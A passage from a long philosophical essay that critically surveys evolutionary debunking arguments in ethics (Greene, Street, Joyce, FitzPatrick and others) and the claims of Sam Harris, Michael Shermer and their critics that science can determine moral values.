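Other experiments count against Greene's account of consequentialist judgment. In 2019 Bence Bago and Wim De Neys asked people to answer such dilemmas under time pressure while remembering a pattern of dots, then gave them time to think and answer again. Most of those who favoured the sacrifice in their final answer had also favoured it in their first. It is therefore doubtful that people usually reach this answer by using slow reasoning to overcome a contrary feeling.

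### Cameras and unfamiliar problems

Greene revised his argument in 2014. He compares the brain to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. As he told the website Edge, the automatic settings are efficient, and the manual mode is slow but lets you handle new kinds of problem. Lott (2016), in *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science*, sets out the new argument:

1. Automatic emotional responses mainly support deontological judgments, and conscious reasoning mainly supports consequentialist ones.
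2. Automatic responses work well only if trial and error has shaped them, whether in our own lives, our culture or our evolutionary past. It would be a "cognitive miracle" if they gave good answers to unfamiliar problems.
3. Trolley cases and many modern moral controversies are unfamiliar problems.
4. So people should rely less on deontological intuitions in such cases.

This improves on the earlier argument because it does not assume that pushing is irrelevant. The second premise is also plausible, since a person who has only driven on dry roads should not trust their reflexes on ice.

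Greene's argument depends heavily on the notion of an unfamiliar problem, which Dale (2020) criticizes in *Neurons and normativity*. Greene counts a problem as probably unfamiliar if it arises from recent cultural change, or if people disagree about it without seeming to disagree about the facts. By the second test, any long-running moral dispute is unfamiliar, even one as old as whether a city may hand over an innocent man to save itself from a siege. Trolley cases also raise an old question, whether it is permissible to kill one person for the benefit of others, even though trolleys are new.

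Reasoning also needs premises, and conscious thought can establish that five is more than one but not that death is bad or that one person's death can make up for another's. If people believe these things because they feel concern for others, consequentialism also depends on an automatic setting. Greene accepts that all moral judgment probably has an emotional component, but suspects that the emotion behind consequentialism works like a currency and the emotion behind deontology like an alarm. Berker replies that the only evidence for this contrast is how the cases feel to Greene.

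Greene's other example concerns incest. Wilson had argued that incest is impermissible because inbreeding is harmful, and Greene uses much the same biology to reach the opposite conclusion in some cases. Joe and Jane are siblings who grew up apart, fall in love as adults, and take precautions against having children. Greene says we ought not to condemn them if our disapproval comes from an emotion that evolved to prevent birth defects, birth defects are not an issue in their case, and we have no other reason to disapprove.

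Lott objects that the biology adds nothing to the argument. If we have a good reason to condemn the couple, such as damage to family life, the origin of our disgust does not weaken it. If we have no such reason, we should stop condemning them, wherever the disgust came from. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks moral judgments always need such reasons. But many philosophers treat a firm intuition as some evidence in itself, even if nobody can yet give a reason for it. Greene's account of the disgust matters to them because it suggests that we would feel it whether or not Joe and Jane were doing anything wrong.

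### Singer and de Lazari-Radek

In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), the Polish philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer made a more systematic attempt to debunk some moral beliefs and keep others. They took the title from Sidgwick and defend his principle that everyone's good counts equally. Most people also believe that they may favour their own children and keep most of what they earn, and that they must not kill one person to save five.

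De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that natural selection explains these competing beliefs. Parents who favoured their own children left more descendants, and so did people who cared for their own group. But strict impartiality seems unlikely to help people pass on their genes. They infer that people who accept it have probably grasped it by reason, as people grasp mathematical truths that were useless to their ancestors.

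The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reply in which the American philosopher William FitzPatrick gives an equally plausible evolutionary explanation of impartiality. Early humans lived mostly among relatives and partners, so a fairly indiscriminate sympathy would have helped them a lot with little downside. In a world of eight billion people, the same sympathy "misfires" on strangers. On this account, philosophers then turn it into a principle and attribute that principle to reason. The belief that suffering is bad, which utilitarians need, is also what one would expect creatures to acquire if pain warned them of injury.

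De Lazari-Radek and Singer could fairly answer that this story may be true of the origins of sympathy, but that people have since found good reasons for impartiality. But a mother who thinks she owes more to her own child can give the same kind of answer. She may say that parenthood has duties of its own, and that she has thought about them as carefully as any utilitarian. If the mere possibility of an evolutionary story discredits a belief, it discredits utilitarianism too. Otherwise, each belief has to be examined separately.

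### Street's dilemma

Some philosophers have accepted that such arguments spread and have turned them on moral beliefs in general. The American philosopher Sharon Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues against realism about all value, including claims about what is good for a person as well as moral claims. She defines realism as the view that some evaluative truths hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, meaning our desires, approvals and judgments about reasons. Her argument runs:

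1. Natural selection has had a tremendous influence on which evaluative judgments people make.
2. A realist must say either that this influence has no relation to the independent evaluative truths or that it has some relation.
3. If it has none, most of our evaluative judgments are probably mistaken, because only an astonishing coincidence could have made them true.
4. If it has some, selection must have favoured ancestors who grasped the truths.
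5. But this is a poor scientific explanation, because a better one is available.
6. So realism leads either to an implausible scepticism or to bad science, and we should reject it.

To support the first premise, Street lists judgments that people in nearly every culture make, such as that we have a greater duty to our own children than to strangers, or that a kindness is a reason to be kind in return. She then considers the reverse judgments, such as that a favour is a reason to harm whoever did it, or that generosity deserves punishment. Nobody thinks this way, and creatures who did would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem to feel some pull towards helping those who have groomed them.

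Street thinks that selection shaped simple tendencies to feel that something "calls for" a response, rather than moral opinions themselves, and that these tendencies later influenced people's considered judgments. If humans had evolved more like lions, bonobos or ants, they would have valued different things. Darwin made the same point using hive-bees.

To support the third premise, Street compares the realist to someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer. The boat might arrive, but nobody should expect it to. A natural reply is that people can steer by reflecting on their values and correcting them. Street answers that people can assess one value only by relying on others, and if all their values are contaminated, so are the ones they use to correct the rest.

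The fifth premise depends on comparing two hypotheses. On the "tracking account", people came to believe that they should care for their children because this is true and knowing it was advantageous. On the "adaptive link account", the belief spread because parents who held it looked after their children. Street compares such beliefs to the mechanism that shuts a Venus flytrap on an insect, since both link a circumstance to a useful response.

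The second account is simpler because it does not require independent truths. It is also clearer, since a person who fails to notice a fire gets burned, but it is not obvious what happens to someone who fails to notice a truth that has no causes or effects. And it explains more, including why people are so ready to treat outsiders worse. The tracking account has no good explanation for this unless outsiders really do matter less.

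Some realists have tried to defend the tracking account. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to it fail, so realists can still accept it. This defence is much more likely to succeed if goodness is a natural property, as Boyd holds, than if it is a non-natural one, as Moore holds.

Street foresaw this move by ethical naturalists. She excludes Railton's theory of a person's good from her target, because on that theory a big enough change in your wants would change what is good for you. She asks naturalists who are realists in her sense how they know which natural facts are the moral ones. They have to work it out from judgments such as that Hitler was depraved, and selection has influenced those judgments too, so the dilemma also applies to how they identify the moral facts.

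She gives a similar answer to realists who say that moral insight is a by-product of general intelligence, like the ability to do astrophysics. She argues that grasping independent truths about value would take a specialised and complicated capacity, which is no more likely than the human eye to have arisen as an accidental by-product of something else. But this comparison assumes that moral insight needs an organ of its own. The realist may think that it needs only reasoning and some moral concepts, just as philosophers can study time without a special organ for it.

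Street also discusses pain, which seems to be bad whatever anyone thinks. She gives the realist two options. If pain need not be something the sufferer dislikes, then a patient on a new drug might enjoy the sensation of a burn, and it is hard to believe that he has a reason to stop it. If pain is by definition a sensation the sufferer wants to end, then its badness depends on the sufferer's attitude. But realists such as Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit can accept the second option. They hold that a person in agony has a reason to stop it even if that person *believes* otherwise, and they need not say that agony would be bad for someone who did not mind it.

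### Joyce's argument

Joyce's argument concerns moral knowledge, and he does not offer an alternative theory on which our moral beliefs turn out true. Ruse and Wilson had concluded from similar premises that there are no objective moral truths. Joyce draws the more careful conclusion that we do not know of any. The argument in *The Evolution of Morality* is roughly this:

1. Evolution explains why people have moral concepts such as obligation and guilt: they strengthened our ancestors' willingness to cooperate.
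2. Psychology and sociology explain which acts people apply the concepts to.
3. Together these explanations are complete, and none of them supposes that any moral claim is true.
4. If we can completely explain a set of beliefs without supposing that any of them is true, and have no other evidence for them, we should not hold them.
5. So we should not claim any moral knowledge.

Belief in witches is a good comparison. Historians can explain witch trials by fear, rivalry and bad law without assuming that witches were real, which is a large part of why nobody now needs to believe in them.

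Isserow (2019), in *Evolutionary Hypotheses and Moral Skepticism*, doubts the first premise. Joyce thinks people needed the idea of an inescapable duty because the desire to cooperate is fickle. But the economist Robert Frank had argued in 1988 that emotions can keep people cooperating. Someone prone to guilt will resist cheating a hunting partner, and others can learn to trust people who blush. Selection tends to use existing traits, so it may not have needed to add moral judgment. Joyce also holds that moral judgment requires language. Isserow points out that people who share information by talking already cooperate a good deal, so any boost from moral judgment came rather late.

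These doubts do not refute Joyce, and Isserow does not claim that they do. She argues that a debunker who has only a story about what *might* have happened has shown only that moral knowledge conflicts with that story. But she thinks the realist still faces a challenge, because if nobody can tell whether moral beliefs arose in a way that tracks the truth, that may itself be a reason to doubt them.

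### Copp, Enoch and the charge of circularity

David Copp, a Canadian philosopher, replied to Street in 2008 with a theory of what moral truths are. Copp thinks they depend on the code that would best enable a society to meet the needs every society has, such as continuing to exist, keeping its members cooperating, and living in reasonable peace with its neighbours. If he is right, people's moral beliefs should be at least roughly true, even though selection did not favour them for being true, because natural selection favoured people who could live by shared rules and cultures that kept harmful rules did badly.

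Street answered that Copp's theory and the moral beliefs he compares with it both come from evolution. He finds the theory plausible because it fits his moral intuitions, which he got from evolution like everyone else, so it is no surprise that they agree. It would be different if God revealed the moral truths separately, so that people could check their beliefs against them.

The Israeli philosopher David Enoch defends non-natural moral truths, which have no effects and so cannot have influenced anyone's beliefs. In *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), he explains the match between these truths and people's moral beliefs by a third factor, just as low air pressure explains both a falling barometer and a storm. Enoch says that selection "aimed" at survival and reproduction, and that survival is at least somewhat good. So beliefs that helped people to survive would tend to be true, although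 the truths and the beliefs did not cause each other.

Street's objection applies here too, because "survival is good" is one of the beliefs in dispute. FitzPatrick adds that the match between moral beliefs and moral truths still depends on luck, and that selection does not really favor survival as such. Male redback spiders, for example, often get eaten while mating. Enoch's explanation also covers only beliefs that line up with the claim that survival is good. It does not help with false beliefs that may have promoted survival, such as the belief that outsiders matter less.

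The main dispute is whether this circularity is fatal. Defenders of Copp and Enoch can say that nobody checks eyesight without using their eyes. Street has a good reply. When biologists use their senses to study how the senses evolved, they find a reason to trust them without assuming anything about value, since animals that could see dangers such as cliffs were more likely to survive. When they study how moral beliefs evolved, they find a reason to trust those beliefs only if they make a moral assumption.

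That is a real difference, but it may not justify scepticism. If people may not use any moral belief, they cannot say what moral truth would be like or how far from it evolution is likely to have led them. The sailor knows that he has probably missed Bermuda because he has a map and knows how small the island is, whereas a person who has set aside every moral belief has no such guide. The argument is therefore strongest against someone who grants that some moral beliefs are probably true and asks which to doubt, and answering that question requires examining particular beliefs.

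### FitzPatrick and the premise of pervasive influence

FitzPatrick thinks that Copp and Enoch concede more than a realist should when they accept that evolution has thoroughly shaped moral beliefs. Suppose a woman believes that human trafficking is wrong because it causes terrible suffering and treats people as goods. If there are moral truths, these features may be exactly what makes it wrong, and she may hold her belief because she has understood this. Her brain evolved, but so did the brains of people who understand quantum field theory, and nobody explains their beliefs about physics by what was useful to early humans.

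So the claim that selection explains all our moral beliefs already assumes that nobody has reached any of them by grasping moral truths, which the realist denies. The same problem affects Joyce's third premise, because his explanation of moral belief is complete only if nobody grasps such truths. Even if a crude idea of fairness evolved to manage the sharing of meat, people may have refined it enough to see that laws denying the vote to one race are unfair.

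FitzPatrick extends this to Darwin's bees, whose morality might come to overlap with ours if enough of them reasoned about their instincts.

Street had tried to block this reply with her remark about contaminated tools. FitzPatrick answers that the tools are contaminated only if selection has saturated our moral thinking, which is what Street had to prove. He is right that she cannot use the premise to defend itself. But she has some independent evidence, since many common values fit the theory of selection so well, and FitzPatrick has yet to explain how anybody grasps that suffering makes an act wrong. The comparison with physics helps less than it seems to, because physicists can test their theories by experiment.

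The evidence on how much of morality evolution fixed is also unsettled. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argued in 2018 that selection gave people a flexible morality, so that they become tribal when they see signs of threat, such as disease or competition from outsiders, but can extend concern to strangers and even animals in safer conditions. If that is correct, much of the content of morality depends on circumstances and perhaps on argument. Street's premise would then be true of some common values, such as care for children, but much less true of beliefs about foreigners, slavery or animal suffering.

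In *Good as Usual*, Williamson argues against treating moral knowledge as exceptional. His argument supports FitzPatrick's side because it means that the debunker, not the person who thinks trafficking is wrong, has to explain why moral beliefs should meet a special standard. It does not explain how people acquire moral knowledge. So the dispute now depends less on evolutionary biology than on which side has the burden of proof.

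### What the arguments would settle

If Greene's argument about personal force is sound, people should give less weight to whether the man on the footbridge is pushed by hand or dropped through a trapdoor. That would not establish consequentialism, because someone could approve of using the trapdoor and still think it wrong to break promises, punish the innocent or take a healthy man's organs to save five patients. In Kitcher's terms, the psychologist has supplied a fact that people can combine with a principle they already hold, that using muscle power makes no moral difference.

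Street's argument would do part of Kitcher's third job, since it would show that no evaluative truths are independent of our attitudes. Biology would supply one premise, and philosophy would supply the rest. The argument would change few everyday judgments, because Street thinks that what people have reason to do depends on what they would value if their values were coherent, and nearly everyone would still have reason to condemn trafficking. The exception is a person with coherent but monstrous values. In a 2009 essay, Street accepted that an emperor who valued torture above everything and made no errors of fact or reasoning would not be mistaken about what he had reason to do. Many philosophers think this counts against her view more strongly than any evolutionary argument supports it.

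If Joyce is correct, the villagers who want to clear their forest and those who want to save it should both stop claiming to know that they are right, though they would still have to decide what to do with the trees. Joyce suggested in an earlier book, *The Myth of Morality* (2001), that people might keep talking in moral terms as a useful fiction, much as a dieter might tell himself that he *must* not touch the cake.

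Joyce's conclusion would also undermine Greene and Singer, who want to discard some moral beliefs and rely on others. They need at least one moral belief to remain justified despite the evolutionary explanation of its origin, and they rely on the belief that suffering is bad and happiness good.

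## Sam Harris and the attempt to measure right and wrong by well-being, 2010 onward

In *The Moral Landscape: How Science Can Determine Human Values* (2010), Sam Harris, an American writer with a doctorate in neuroscience, started from the belief that suffering is bad, which Greene and Singer also rely on. He argued that morality concerns the well-being of conscious creatures, that well-being depends on facts about brains and the world, and that scientists can therefore, in principle, find out what is right. Unlike Spencer and Wilson, he did not look to evolution for a standard of conduct.

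### From well-being to moral truths

Harris asks his readers to compare two lives. In the first, as retold in Meacham's *Philosophy Now* review, *The Moral Landscape*, soldiers have just murdered a homeless woman's seven-year-old daughter in front of her, and she now fears for her own life. In the second, a person has a loving marriage, absorbing work and a billion-dollar grant to help poor children. Harris thinks anyone who cares about anything will see that the second life is better, and that the difference depends on facts about laws, armies, schools and nervous systems.

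Harris (2011), in *Response to Critics of The Moral Landscape*, put the argument briefly:

1. Values depend on conscious minds, which can experience well-being and suffering.
2. Conscious minds are natural phenomena, and the laws of nature constrain them.
3. So questions of morality have right and wrong answers that scientists could in principle find, and some people and cultures are mistaken about them.

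Harris's conclusion needs a stronger premise than his first one. Promises also depend on conscious minds, but someone may think that keeping a promise matters even if nobody feels better as a result. Harris does hold the stronger premise, that nobody can coherently care about anything except for its actual or possible effects on someone's experience.

Harris holds that moral questions can have true answers even when scientists cannot find them in practice. There is an exact number of birds in the air at this moment, though nobody could count them before it changed. Likewise, he thinks there may be a true answer to whether a certain couple's divorce will be better for everyone concerned, even if no one can ever work it out. This is a good reply to critics who infer from our ignorance that there is nothing to know. But ignorance is only one of the obstacles, because the couple might know exactly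 how everyone would fare and still disagree about how much the children's unhappiness should count against their own.

Harris supports the premise about well-being mainly with an extreme case in which every conscious creature suffers as much as it can for as long as it can. He calls this the worst possible misery for everyone, and says that if it isn't bad, the word "bad" has no meaning. He compares someone who denies that it is bad to someone who denies that a self-contradictory argument is illogical.

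The American philosopher Thomas Nagel agreed, in a review that Harris quotes, that a world of universal misery would be worse than a happy one. But Nagel thought this was simply true, and that it was a mistake to look for physical facts that make it true. So he supports Harris's moral realism but not his claim that science can determine human values. Accepting the extreme case also commits people to very little. A Kantian can accept that universal misery is bad and still think honesty matters for its own sake. An egoist can accept it too, since he would also be miserable.

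Harris also used brain research to question whether beliefs about facts and beliefs about values are fundamentally different. In 2008 he and two colleagues scanned fourteen people while they judged whether statements were true, on subjects ranging from arithmetic to ethics. Whatever the subject, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, was more active when people accepted a statement than when they rejected one. But people who accept a false sum presumably show the same activity as people who accept a true one, so the scans are not evidence about whether experiments could confirm ethical statements.

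### The comparison with medicine

The most common objection was that Harris had assumed his main value instead of discovering it. The Australian philosopher Russell Blackford, whose review Harris considered the most searching, wrote that an "ought" was built into the book's foundations. Writing about *The Moral Landscape*, the physicist Sean Carroll (2011) accepted that people make moral mistakes when they misunderstand the world, but denied that this makes morality part of science.

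Harris answered by comparing morality with medicine. Scientists cannot prove that people should value health, and some people don't. "Health" is also hard to define. A man who can jump only 30 inches is not ill, but a professional basketball player whose jump has suddenly fallen from 40 inches to 30 should see a doctor. Yet nobody concludes that medicine is unscientific. Harris added that all scientists presuppose values, such as respect for evidence and logical consistency, and that they need not apologise for it. He thought a science of morality could likewise presuppose that universal misery is bad.

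The comparison with medicine answers anyone who thinks that a science must be free of values or that its central term must have a sharp definition. It is a weaker defence of the claim that science determines values. If a woman is thinking of giving a kidney to a stranger, her doctors can tell her the risks to her and the benefits to him, but whether she ought to do it is not a medical question. Medicine can take the value of health for granted because people decide how much health matters, compared with everything else, in ethics. A science of morality cannot leave that question to another field.

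Harris's comparison of well-being with evidence and logic also fails because a person can reject well-being as the basic value without refuting himself. Someone who argues against logic has to use it, and someone who offers evidence that evidence is worthless refutes himself. But someone who respects evidence can consistently argue, even if wrongly, that some truths are worth knowing even if they make everyone a little less happy. And if every discipline may choose its own basic value, a defender of duelling could found a science of honour and argue that, like physics, it has to start from some assumption.

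Blackford also raised the case of a selfish person, Alice, who can agree that some action would do most for the world's well-being and still ask why she should care. Harris replied that people can say the same about science, and that one world is better than another whether or not Alice cares. This is reasonable, and Railton had said much the same about the knave. But Harris went further and imagined a happy civilisation in which a few people still want to torture their neighbours, until scientists painlessly alter their brains. Afterwards, Harris says, they would see that they had been wrong, because they had not known what they were missing.

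But a tyrant could use the same procedure to alter his starving subjects until they loved him and pitied their former selves for wanting freedom. Harris would say that they were not really flourishing. If so, approval after the change does not show that the change was good, either for the subjects or for the torturers.

### Ryan Born's essay

In August 2013 Harris invited anyone to refute the book's central argument in under 1,000 words. The best entry would win $2,000, or $20,000 if it changed his mind. Harris (2014), in *The Moral Landscape Challenge*, published the result with a report by Blackford, the contest's judge. Entrants submitted more than 400 essays. Many entrants saw merit in the book but also a serious weakness, though they disagreed about what it was.

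The winner was Ryan Born, who had taught philosophy at Georgia State University. Born argued that the values scientists share, such as consistency, guide their choice between theories without deciding in advance which theory will win. Harris's two basic assumptions, that well-being is the only thing good in itself and that people ought to maximise it, rule out every theory on which something else matters before any research begins. Born also rejected the comparison with medicine. He argued that no one can conceive of medicine without the aim of promoting health, but people can conceive of several rival accounts of morality, and a science of morality ought to find out which is correct.

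Harris (2014), in *Clarifying the Moral Landscape*, was not persuaded. He replied to Born's first point that his own view leaves a great deal open, because there may be countless ways to flourish, many of them stranger than anyone can imagine. This is true, but it does not answer Born's complaint that Harris had decided what to look for.

Harris also argued that Born's rival theories do not really compete with his own. He reasoned that nobody would defend Kant's moral law if it reliably made everyone miserable, so Kantians must care about consequences. They probably do, but a woman who would give up a rule to prevent universal misery may still keep a promise when breaking it would make people slightly happier. Her willingness to make an exception shows only that well-being is one of the things that matter to her.

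Harris's account of "ought" was close to Wilson's. He said that "You shouldn't lie" is synonymous with a description of what lying does, such as complicating people's lives and undermining trust. Moore's open question raises a difficulty for this account, because a nurse may be certain that a lie would comfort a dying man and harm no one, and still wonder whether she should tell it. Harris added that nobody is under an obligation to be good, any more than to be clever. On this view, a scientist can tell people which states of the world are better but not that they must bring them about, which is a smaller claim than most readers thought he was making.

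He also made a concession about the word "science". He called his subtitle an "albatross" and explained that by science he meant all justified beliefs about the world, so a plumber who tests a pipe for leaks is doing science. Harris did not mind if readers accepted that there are moral truths but did not call the search for them science. But so wide a definition includes much of moral philosophy, which ends the dispute that the subtitle started. The American historian Richard Carrier, who defends Harris's main thesis, thinks Harris should have learned from Born's criticism but learned nothing.

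### Five people and two sets of laws

Harris has since repeated his argument several times, for instance in *Facts & Values* (2024), an episode of his podcast Making Sense. In June 2026 he discussed it on stage with the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins. According to Shortform's *Sam Harris Receives the 2026 Richard Dawkins Award*, he called the separation of "is" from "ought" a linguistic trick and described morality as a navigation problem, in which conscious beings can take better or worse routes between many possible states, some wonderful and some terrible. In the book he pictures these states as a landscape whose peaks are the heights of well-being.

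To give a society a height on Harris's moral landscape, somebody has to combine its members' well-being into a single figure. Suppose a perfect instrument measures well-being from 0, the worst possible misery, to 10. Under one set of laws, five people each score 6. Under another, four score 9 and the fifth scores 1.

| Way of combining the scores | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 9, 9, 9, 9, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Better laws |
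|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add them | 30 | 37 | 0 | Second |
| Take the lowest | 6 | 1 | 0 | First |
| Multiply them, so that a very low score counts heavily | 7,776 | 6,561 | 0 | First |

Each rule ranks universal misery last, so Harris's extreme case cannot help anyone choose between them. Better measurement cannot settle the choice either, because people may agree on everyone's well-being scores under the two sets of laws and still disagree about whether a gain of 3 for each of four people justifies a loss of 5 for one.

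Harris's own statements can support either set of laws. *Can Science Justify Universal Human Rights?*, another entry in the contest, quotes the book's aim of happiness "for the greatest number of people", which favours the second set. It also attributes to Harris the view that flourishing should be available to everyone, not just a privileged few, which favours the first.

The American biologist Jerry Coyne suggested a repair in Why Evolution Is True's *Sam Harris and the Moral Landscape Challenge* (2014), which was to add the "veil of ignorance", Rawls's name for not knowing one's place in society when choosing its rules. A person behind the veil would be certain to score 6 under the first laws. Under the second, they would have a four in five chance of scoring 9 and a one in five chance of scoring 1, an average of 7.4. Rawls thought that people in this position should protect themselves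 against the worst outcome. The economist John Harsanyi, who had proposed a similar test before him, thought that they should choose the highest average. So the veil does not settle the case until we decide how cautious the choosers should be. Using it also assumes that rules ought to be fair, and that assumption does not come from measurement.

Harris admits that collective well-being is a difficult subject. One of the best-known difficulties is the British philosopher Derek Parfit's "Repugnant Conclusion." Suppose each life gets a score for well-being, with 0 for a life that is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. Ten billion people at 8 have a total of 80 billion, while a thousand billion people at 0.1, whose lives are barely worth living, have a total of 100 billion. If only the total matters, the second world is better, which few people can believe.

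Harris compares such puzzles to Zeno's ancient argument that nobody can cross a room, because one must first go halfway, then half of what remains, and so on for ever. People were right to go on believing in motion before mathematicians found the error, but they had seen one another cross rooms, and the mathematics had to agree with what they saw. No similar observation can show whether total well-being matters more than average well-being. Harris can reasonably say that Parfit's puzzle does not refute the existence of moral truths, but he has not said how an observation could solve it.

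### What a score out of ten can show

The example assumed a perfect instrument, but in practice researchers mostly measure well-being by asking people about it. Gallup asks people to place their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10, where 10 is the best possible life for them and 0 the worst. In the *World Happiness Report* for 2025, which relies on Gallup's surveys, the average was about 7.7 in Finland and 1.4 in Afghanistan.

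Carroll had objected that he did not know what a unit of well-being was. Harris replied that nobody knows what a unit of depression is either, and psychologists study that. Harris is right that psychologists can learn a great deal without a unit. If the same people report lower well-being after they lose their jobs, and the drop is larger than the loss of income explains, researchers have learned something about unemployment. Units matter when someone wants to add up gains and losses for different people, as the total in the table requires.

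Suppose the five people's answers of 1, 6 and 9 are in the right order but the steps between them are unequal. If an answer of 6 stands for 8 units of well-being, while 1 and 9 stand for 1 and 9, the first set of laws yields 40 units and the second 37. The ranking by total has reversed, though nobody has changed an answer. The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang showed in 2019 that this is a serious problem for research on happiness. They took nine well-known findings about average happiness and reversed each one by stretching the scale in ways the data allowed.

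Some evidence suggests that people do use roughly equal steps. A 2022 study by Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald followed tens of thousands of people in three countries, some for decades. People who gave low scores to their job, partner or neighbourhood were more likely to leave it later, and the chance of leaving rose by fairly similar amounts for each point down the scale. This makes the more extreme stretching of the scale look unlikely, but it concerns the average person, and two people who feel the same may still give scores as different as 6 and 8.

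To examine whether people use rating scales in the same way, Daniel Benjamin and colleagues asked about 3,350 people in a 2023 study to rate things for which the right answer was the same for everybody. The ratings differed a good deal, and the differences were related to characteristics such as age. Researchers can use such questions to adjust people's other answers, assuming that someone who rates everything high will rate life high too. The adjustment changed some standard findings but not others. Comparisons of well-being between people are therefore possible but uncertain, and they are most believable for large groups and large differences.

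One person's judgments of his own well-being can also conflict. In 1993 Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had 32 men hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial the men did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water became slightly less cold. The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one and some extra, yet 22 of the 32 chose to repeat it. They remembered it as less bad because it ended better. Measuring well-being moment by moment and asking people to look back would rank the two trials differently, and more data will not show which method measures what matters.

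In *How to Do the Most Good*, a 2025 episode of his podcast Making Sense, Harris discussed this conflict and the validity of happiness surveys with the philosopher Michael Plant. They also discussed Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which would give a person any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Many people would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they want to actually have friends and do things, not just feel as if they do. If they are right, even a perfect measure of experience would leave out part of a good life.

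Plant argues that treating depression can do more good than giving poor people cash. Harris hopes for practical results like this, and it may be correct, but it depends on a judgment about how a depressed person's gain compares with a poor person's. Governments make similar judgments. Since 2021 the British Treasury has suggested a standard value of £13,000 for raising one person's life satisfaction by one point out of ten for a year. An official who applied this figure to the five people and ignored distribution would value the second set of laws at £91,000 a year more than the first. The calculation would be correct, but the fifth person might reasonably ask who chose this method.

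### Shermer's moral arc

The American writer Michael Shermer, publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, read Wilson's *Consilience* and set out to see how far science could go in ethics. His book *The Moral Arc* (2015) argues that people have treated one another better over the last few centuries, and that science and reason deserve much of the credit. His Scientific American column *How Science Can Inform Ethics and Champion Sentient Beings* gives the core of the theory, which starts from the survival and flourishing of sentient beings. Shermer argues that natural selection acts mainly on individual organisms, not groups, so individuals "ought not to be subservient to the collective". The drive to survive is part of their nature, so he thinks they have a natural right to pursue survival. On this view, slavery and torture are wrong because they reduce survival and flourishing.

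Shermer moves from a claim about what natural selection acts on to a claim about how individuals ought to be treated, which is the step Hume asked writers to explain. His argument also makes human rights depend, oddly, on how selection works. If Wilson's later view of group selection is right, the argument would seem to give groups a claim on their members, and people would have to wait for biologists to agree before they knew whether a state may sacrifice a citizen. Shermer also says that individuals matter because they can suffer, which is much more plausible and does not depend on how selection works.

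The South African physicist George Ellis criticised Shermer's view. Shermer (2017) replied in *Mr. Hume* that Johannes Kepler was bound to discover that the planets move in ellipses, because they do and his measurements were accurate. Social scientists, Shermer said, will likewise discover that democracies are better than autocracies, that torture does not curb crime, and that black people do not like being enslaved.

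Shermer repeated this passage almost word for word in January 2026, when he published a new book, *Truth* (Shermer, 2026), with a chapter on moral truths. But the list mixes descriptive claims with moral ones. That people do not like being enslaved is a descriptive claim, and slave owners already knew it, which is why they paid for overseers and slave patrols. They needed to accept the moral claim that enslaved people's wishes mattered. There is also no obvious moral equivalent of Kepler's evidence. He gave up a promising theory of the orbit of Mars because it differed from the observations by eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the width of the full moon.

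Shermer has a better argument, which does not come from biology. In The Michael Shermer Show's *Truth Still Matters (And Here's Why)* (2026), he starts from Abraham Lincoln's remark that as he would not be a slave, so he would not be a master. Shermer calls this the principle of interchangeable perspectives and borrows a defence of it from the psychologist Steven Pinker. If I ask you not to run me over, I cannot expect you to listen while I keep the right to run you over, because there is nothing special about being me. Pinker thinks anyone who reasons about morality will arrive at this principle, much as anyone who understands addition will find that two and two make four.

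This is a serious argument, and Sidgwick would have recognised it. But Pinker allows an exception for a "galactic overlord", who has no need to persuade anyone, and a slave owner with armed men and friendly courts was in much the same position. To show that the owner was wrong, and not merely unable to convince his slaves, we must add the principle that people ought to act only on reasons they could offer to everyone affected. This is a good principle, but people reach it by thinking about what a fair reason is, and no survey or experiment established it.

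Shermer acknowledges Ellis's worry that his theory may reflect only the outlook of rich, educated Western societies. He says scientists might one day find that most people do not mind starvation, illiteracy or slavery, but he doubts it, and asks whether his listeners would rather live in North or South Korea. Almost everyone would give the same answer, which is good evidence about what people want. It supports a moral conclusion if we grant, as Shermer does from the start, that what matters is what sentient beings need to flourish.

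### Three levels of finding

In 2018 the sociologist James Davison Hunter and the philosopher Paul Nedelisky, both at the University of Virginia, published a history of the whole enterprise. Hunter and Nedelisky, in *Science and the Good*, treat Wilson, Harris, Greene and others as leaders of a "new moral science", the latest stage of a quest that has lasted for centuries and failed. Patheos' *What Has Science (actually) Found about Morality?* quotes their three levels of possible result:

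- **Level One** findings would show what is right or wrong, or how people should live.
- **Level Two** findings would fall short of that but give evidence for or against some moral claim or theory.
- **Level Three** findings describe such things as the origins of morality or what happens in the brain when people make moral judgments.

Hunter and Nedelisky examined research on kin selection, apes and monkeys, brain scans and moral psychology. They concluded that even the best of it reaches only Level Three.

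They seem to be right about Level One. Whether Level Two is empty depends on which premises scientists may rely on. Greene's finding about personal force, for example, counts against part of the objection to pushing the man off the footbridge, but only if we already think that muscle power makes no moral difference. If scientists may rely on a premise like that, there are many Level Two findings, including a large number in medical journals. If they may not, Hume's gap makes Level Two hard to reach whatever researchers discover, so there was little need to search through centuries of results. This stricter standard also seems too demanding, since physicists rely on background assumptions when they treat a measurement as evidence for a theory.

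In Nolan's interview *The Amorality of the New Moral Science*, Nedelisky compares the scientists to a man who searches a beach with a metal detector and reports that there is no driftwood. Instruments detect what people can observe, and no instrument detects value. The comparison is a fair warning to anyone who concludes from brain scans that there are no moral truths. But it does not show that moral truths exist, and anyone who says they do needs to explain how to find them. Nedelisky says that religion remains one of the best ways to know about morality, but religions disagree about much of it, so that claim needs its own defence.

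Hunter and Nedelisky also accuse the new moral scientists of nihilism, the view that nothing is really right or wrong. Nedelisky says that almost all of them privately hold this view and use moral language only to pursue what they happen to want. That describes Ruse much better than Harris, who wrote his book to argue the opposite. Hunter and Nedelisky can answer that Harris cannot justify his belief in moral truths if everything that exists is physical. But Boyd and Railton, who defend ethical naturalism, disagree, and a survey of laboratory findings does not settle that dispute.

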